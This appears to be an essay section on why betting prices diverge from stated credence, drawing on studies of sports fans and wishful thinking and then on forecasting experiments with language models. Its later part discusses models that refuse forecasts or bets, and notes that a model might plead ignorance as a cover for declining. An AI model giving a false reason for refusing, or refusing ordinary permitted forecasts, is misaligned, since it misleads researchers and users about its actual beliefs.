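A bettor usually survives an epidemic, a war or a lost election and can collect her winnings, so bets on such events avoid the worst problems of bets on extinction and shutdown. But their prices can still differ from her credence. The prize may be worth more or less to her if the event happens. She may dislike the bet itself, for instance because it seems wrong to profit from a disaster. Or she may dread the event so much that she persuades herself it is unlikely.

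### What each effect does to the price

Suppose a woman thinks the probability of an epidemic in her city this winter is 0.2. An experimenter offers her one ticket that pays 10 dollars if the epidemic comes and another that pays 10 dollars if it doesn't. If nothing distorts her choices, she will pay up to 2 dollars for the first and up to 8 dollars for the second, or 20 and 80 cents per dollar of payout.

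If she would lose her job in an epidemic, a dollar might be worth twice as much to her then, so r would be 2 and she would pay up to 33 cents per dollar of payout for the first ticket. If instead the shops would close and leave her little to buy, r might be 1/2, and she would pay up to 11 cents.

Now suppose instead that a dollar is worth the same to her either way, but that holding a ticket on the epidemic bothers her as much as losing one dollar. For a ticket that pays S dollars, she pays at most

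0.2 × S − 1.

She will pay at most 1 dollar for a 10-dollar ticket, or 10 cents per dollar of prize. For a 100-dollar ticket she will pay up to 19 dollars, or 19 cents per dollar, because the same discomfort is smaller relative to the prize. She turns down a 4-dollar ticket even if it is free.

Finally, suppose her wish for a healthy winter lowers her credence to 0.1. She then bets like anyone else with a credence of 0.1 and says 10 percent when asked.

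| What distorts her choices | Price of a ticket on the epidemic | Price of a ticket on no epidemic | Probability she states | Effect of much larger payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | None |
| Money is worth twice as much in an epidemic | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.20 | Price falls towards 0.20 as the winnings replace her lost income |
| Money is worth half as much in an epidemic | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.20 | None |
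| Profiting from an epidemic bothers her | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Price rises towards 0.20 |
| She believes what she hopes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | None |

The same table applies to a hoped-for event, such as the success of a new cure, with the cure's failure in place of the epidemic.

The price of 0.10 or 0.11 alone does not distinguish the last three rows. The ticket on no epidemic identifies the woman who dislikes profiting from an epidemic, because her two prices add up to less than 1. This still works if her discomfort grows with her winnings. If she valued each dollar won on an epidemic at 50 cents, larger payouts would not help, but her prices would be 0.11 and 0.80. An observer could tell the other two women apart only by asking them for a probability, and only if they answered honestly.

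Offering someone a free ticket is the clearest test of whether she dislikes the bet. She should accept it even if she thinks the epidemic unlikely, since it might pay. If she would have no use for the money, she has no reason to accept or refuse it. A firm refusal means that she dislikes something about the bet itself, unless she is like the ascetic Mr Smith, who would rather not have the money.

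### Fans who turn down free money

Many sports fans refuse free bets against their own team. In *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2016), Carey Morewedge, Simone Tang and Richard Larrick offered people bets against their preferred presidential candidates and their favourite baseball, American football, basketball and hockey teams. In two of the studies, more than 45 percent of college sports fans turned down a free bet that would have paid five real dollars if their team lost. If a fan who refused thought her team had an even chance of losing, and would have valued the money as much after a loss as at any other time, then the bet was worth 2.50 dollars to her on average, and accepting it would have bothered her more than losing that amount.

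Economists might have expected fans to want such bets, because money can be a consolation. The football supporter in the first section found ten euros equally useful after a victory or a defeat, but another fan might not. Suppose she has 100 dollars, a victory is worth another 100 dollars to her, and her satisfaction is the logarithm of the total. She is at 200 if her team wins and 100 if it loses, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after a defeat. If she thinks the match is even, she should be willing to pay up to 67 cents for a small ticket that pays a dollar if her team loses. Because she wants compensation, she would pay more for the ticket than her credence in defeat. In The New York Times' *Why You Should Bet Against Your Candidate*, Morewedge recommends betting this way, with a consolation prize of 1,000 dollars "or whatever it takes". A fan who refuses the ticket even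 for free does the opposite, and an observer who read her refusal as a belief would conclude that she was certain of victory.

Morewedge and his colleagues attribute the refusals to identity, arguing that a fan who bets against her team signals to herself that she is less loyal than she thought. They found that neither optimism nor a general dislike of hedging explained the results, since the same people readily accepted hedges that had no bearing on their loyalties. Higher rewards made fans more willing to bet against their team, as we would expect if the discomfort of doing so were roughly fixed.

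*Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*, a Journalist's Resource summary of the experiments, reports that the researchers found no sign of superstition or of a moral objection to profiting from suffering. Fans willingly bet on outcomes that would make their rivals' supporters miserable. Comparing a bet against their own side to insurance didn't make them more willing to take it. So these experiments are good evidence that people dislike betting against their own side, but not that they would refuse to profit from an epidemic.

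Loyalty to other people has a similar effect. *Disloyalty aversion* (Tang, Morewedge and colleagues, 2017) reports seven studies in which people were more reluctant to bet on the failure of someone close to them than on their own failure, but no more reluctant to bet on a stranger's failure than on their own. The reluctance to bet on a close friend's failure persisted when the bets were private and, in most of the studies, even when failure paid more than success or was the most likely result.

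All three effects may have been at work in an experiment during the 2018 football World Cup. For *Does it pay to bet on your favourite to win?*, Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues (2020) recruited 94 people at the University of Warwick who listed England among their three favourite teams. Before each of six England matches, some of them received 3 pounds and chose whether to keep it or bet it, at a real bookmaker's odds, on England, the opponent or a draw. Over 192 choices, they bet on England 52.6 percent of the time, bet on the opponent 17.2 percent of the time and kept the money about a quarter of the time. A 3-pound bet on Tunisia, England's first opponent, would have returned 27 pounds.

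The participants also rated possible reasons for their choice. Two reasons predicted betting on England instead of keeping the money. One was that England had the best chance of winning, and the other was that they would not enjoy the money if the other team won. The second reason implies a value ratio below 1 for an England defeat, as in the election expert's case but less extreme. The estimated effect of wanting to be loyal was in the same direction, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. This is weak evidence about how much each motive mattered, because people may not know why they bet as they do and the analysis used only 143 choices. But it suggests that an observer should not assume loyalty is the only motive.

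The supporters may also have overestimated how bad it would feel to bet against their team, as Kossuth and colleagues conclude. After England lost, those who had chosen to bet on England reported a drop in general happiness 0.4 to 0.9 points larger, on a seven-point scale, than those who had kept their money. Those who had chosen to bet against England showed no significant extra drop. The evidence is weaker for people assigned at random to bet against England. In the simplest analysis, their happiness fell about as much as that of people who had backed England. But a bettor decides before the match, so the r in her price reflects how much she expects to enjoy the money, even if she is wrong.

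*An Investigation of Highly Identified Fans Who Bet Against their Favorite Teams*, which draws on 190 survey responses and two focus groups, describes people who bet against their team because they are fans and want some compensation for a defeat they expect. Others in the study were gamblers whose bets had nothing to do with being fans. Two equally loyal fans with the same credence could therefore price the same bet differently, one above that credence and the other below it.

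### Wishful thinking in people

People often expect what they want. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Their wishes may not have caused these predictions, since supporters of each man may have read different newspapers, and some voters may have preferred Roosevelt because they expected him to win.

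*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied the desirability of an outcome that participants had no real control over. Most of these experiments used packs of cards. In a 1951 experiment by Marks, children drew from packs with a known share of picture cards. A picture card won a point in some packs and lost one in others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw a picture card if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point.

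Adults showed a smaller effect. Across 12 groups of participants, the odds that people predicted an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when they wanted it as when they didn't. If 40 percent predicted an unwanted card, for example, about 60 percent would predict a wanted one. Incentives for accuracy barely reduced the effect, though only a few studies tested this.

When researchers asked for a probability instead of a prediction, the effect disappeared in games of chance, averaging 0.01 standard deviations across nine groups. For more realistic events, such as a dart contest between two teams, the average was small, at 0.20, and results were inconsistent across studies. In one study, people were too optimistic about their teammate's chances in easy trivia categories and too pessimistic in hard ones.

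*The Desirability Bias In Predictions* proposes an explanation called biased guessing. People judge the odds realistically, but when they must name one outcome and the choice feels arbitrary, they name the one they would like. Someone who knows that half the cards are pictures can truthfully say "50 percent" and then guess "picture" because a picture would pay her.

Only four of the experiments that Krizan and Windschitl reviewed measured bets. In one, 62 percent of participants bet more on desirable cards than on undesirable ones, and 22.5 percent did the reverse. Krizan and Windschitl do not take this as proof that the participants thought the desirable cards more likely. Betting on an undesirable card meant betting against themselves, and people may avoid such bets because they seem unlucky, dull or hard to work out. Later experiments with sports fans show that this caution was justified,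 although they point to loyalty as the reason people avoid betting against themselves.

Some later evidence favours real wishful thinking. *Hope Over Experience*, whose abstract is quoted in the blog post *Can we be objective about future outcomes?* (2011), studied people's predictions about their preferred teams. Their optimism followed which teams they preferred and was as strong after four months as after four weeks, so feedback evidently did not eliminate it. But biased guessing should also appear in predictions about who will win, so asking for probabilities would have been a better test.

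### Optimism in model forecasts

Researchers have begun to look for similar leanings in language models. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about 60 everyday situations, such as whether someone would pass an exam. They asked for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. Each model's score is

probability of success + probability of failure − 100,

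averaged over the situations, with probabilities in percent. They call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, including GPT-5.4 at 10.0 and Llama 3.3 70B at 13.1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

These scores are a poor measure of optimism. A model that raises its estimate of success from 50 to 70 percent out of hope, and lowers its estimate of failure to 30 percent, scores zero, while a model that overestimates whatever the question mentions, good or bad, scores above zero. In Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of failure. Their formula gives it a score of −15, which classifies it as a pessimist. They also split the score into a part for success and a part for failure, which can reveal these cases, but their main comparison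 labels models by the total. That comparison shows that the models' probabilities for an event and its opposite don't add up to 100 percent.

Their other results are more informative about what might distort a forecast. When the question stated the probability, every model repeated it accurately. Training a model to act as an assistant raised scores by 15 to 41 points for all four Llama models they tested and lowered them by 6 to 16 points for all five Qwen models. A price that seems to show what a model hopes for may therefore be partly due to how its developer trained it to answer questions.

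In medical forecasts, language models seem to give bad news more weight than good news. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models revised their forecasts more when a patient's evidence worsened than when it improved by a matching amount. When the evidence was strong, the worsening led to the larger proportional revision in about 67 percent of cases and the improvement in about 27 percent. Bayes' rule alone would produce some of this asymmetry. If a patient's risk is 20 percent, evidence that multiplies the odds by four raises it to 50 percent, while evidence that divides the odds by four lowers it only to 6 percent. At a risk of 80 percent, Bayes' rule would make the improvement cause the larger change, but the models still revised more for worsening evidence at every level of initial risk. This is the opposite of wishful thinking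 and could be excessive caution learned in training.

An older study, *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), found the opposite bias in tasks where models learned from the results of choices. The models learned more from better-than-expected results than from worse-than-expected ones, but only when the prompt implied that the model itself was choosing. For options they had not chosen, they learned more from worse-than-expected results.

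None of these experiments changed how much a model wanted an outcome while keeping the evidence the same, which is the condition Krizan and Windschitl set for studies of people. Their review includes a design by Bar-Hillel and Budescu that would transfer easily to models. People were asked how likely the Dow Jones share index was to move by at least 20 points in a week. Some would receive a lottery ticket if it did, and others if it didn't. The two groups gave similar probabilities. With a model, the experimenter could promise 100 dollars to a charity it favours if the index moves that much, and in other conversations if it doesn't. Asking for a plain probability, without a score or a bet, would keep r out of the answer. Asking for a yes or no as well could test whether the model guesses in the direction it would like.

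Another approach is to change the model internally. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) describes a method for forecasting stocks from overnight news. Without changing the prompt, the researchers strengthen or weaken an internal feature associated with positive sentiment and compare the resulting trading strategies. If the same adjustment changed both a model's stated probability of a war and its bets on one, it would be affecting the forecast and not just the value of the prize. This wouldn't show that the model had been hoping for peace, since a feature for positive language may have nothing to do with what a model wants.

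Forecasts of disasters are hard to check against what happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that researchers often write forecasting questions from old news articles, which cover events that happened much more than events that didn't. Suppose 5 percent of early warnings are followed by an outbreak, but those warnings get so much more coverage that they make up half the questions. A model that correctly gives each warning a 5 percent chance of an outbreak would then look far too optimistic.

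### When a refusal looks like a low credence

A model may decline to bet on an epidemic because it was trained not to make light of illness or profit from it. Suppose its credence that an epidemic will occur is 0.3. An experimenter offers it tickets on the epidemic at one cent, two cents and so on, and records the highest price it accepts. The model declines them all, so he records a price of zero and concludes that it considers an epidemic almost impossible.

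The mistake is harder to spot if the model refuses only sometimes. Suppose it declines every ticket in 60 percent of conversations. In the other 40 percent, it bets in line with its credence of 0.30. The average of its highest prices is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. That looks like a reasonable forecast, and the average doesn't show that the model gave two different kinds of answer.

The experimenter can learn more by also offering tickets that pay if there is no epidemic and by asking for a probability.

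| The model | Highest price for a ticket on the epidemic | Highest price for a ticket on no epidemic | Stated probability of the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks an epidemic very unlikely | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Has a credence of 0.3 but won't profit from an epidemic | Refuses | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Has a credence of 0.3 but won't gamble | Refuses | Refuses | 0.30 |
| Has a credence of 0.3 but no use for the prize in an epidemic | 0 | Almost 1 | 0.30 |
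| Has a credence of 0.3 but won't discuss epidemics | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Smolin and Wilder describe a model that assigns an event a 60 percent probability but rejects a bet on it at 2 to 1. For an ordinary event, this could mean that a dollar is worth less than a third as much to the model if the event happens as if it doesn't. If the event is a massacre, a trained refusal is at least as likely an explanation. Their own bets were on subjects that give a model much less reason to refuse.

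*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), which tested models on true-or-false questions about the news, treated refusals to forecast as a sign that a model lacked knowledge. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B refused roughly 10 to 30 percent of the time, with answers such as "I cannot predict the future", and in some months they scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. If refusals count as errors, a model that refuses a fifth of the questions and gets 60 percent of the others right scores 48 percent. Lack of knowledge is a plausible explanation for refusals about ordinary news, and the models refused less when given relevant articles. A model that objects to the subject should keep refusing however many articles it reads, so supplying information is a simple way to distinguish objection from ignorance.

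In Cho and Koshiyama's data, a refusal could look like a forecast of exactly 50 percent. They excluded these answers from their scores because the models' refusal rates ranged from 2 to 30 percent. An experimenter who included them would conclude that the model thought a frightening event was as likely as not, so a refusal can make a credence look too high as well as too low.

He could sort the refusals by the reasons the models give. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, uses another model to separate refusals for safety from refusals for lack of information. The researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and found that the classifier had wrongly counted some responses as refusals when the model apologised for having no access to documents but then gave an informative answer. A model's stated reason may also be wrong, since a model trained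 to avoid a subject could easily learn to plead ignorance as a polite way to decline.

A low overall refusal rate is weak evidence that a model will price bets on harmful events. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of questions on military law and conduct, the model that refused most often refused only 1.7 percent of the questions. But refusals tended to concentrate in the gravest cases, such as questions about when soldiers may open fire or how they should handle detainees. If a model behaved the same way with bets, it would price tickets on elections and football normally but refuse those on wars, and an average over all the tickets would hide this.

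None of these studies offered a model a bet on a harmful event or tested whether neutral wording changes the answer. An experimenter could do both by showing the model a health ministry table, then offering one ticket on "more than 10,000 people die of influenza" and another on "the figure in row 12 of the health ministry's table exceeds 10,000". If the model refused the first ticket but bought the second at 30 cents, the wording of the first probably triggered the refusal. The experimenter would also need to ask for a probability under each wording, because vivid language might change the model's forecast as well as its willingness to bet. A model that understood what row 12 counted might refuse both tickets.

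The experimenter can also change the prize. A model that won't profit from an epidemic may accept a ticket that pays for nurses and medicines if one comes. But that money is worth far more in an epidemic than in a healthy winter, so r is well above 1. If r were 4, a model with a credence of 0.3 would price the ticket at about 0.63. The resulting forecast would be much too high, whereas the original prize produced one that was much too low.
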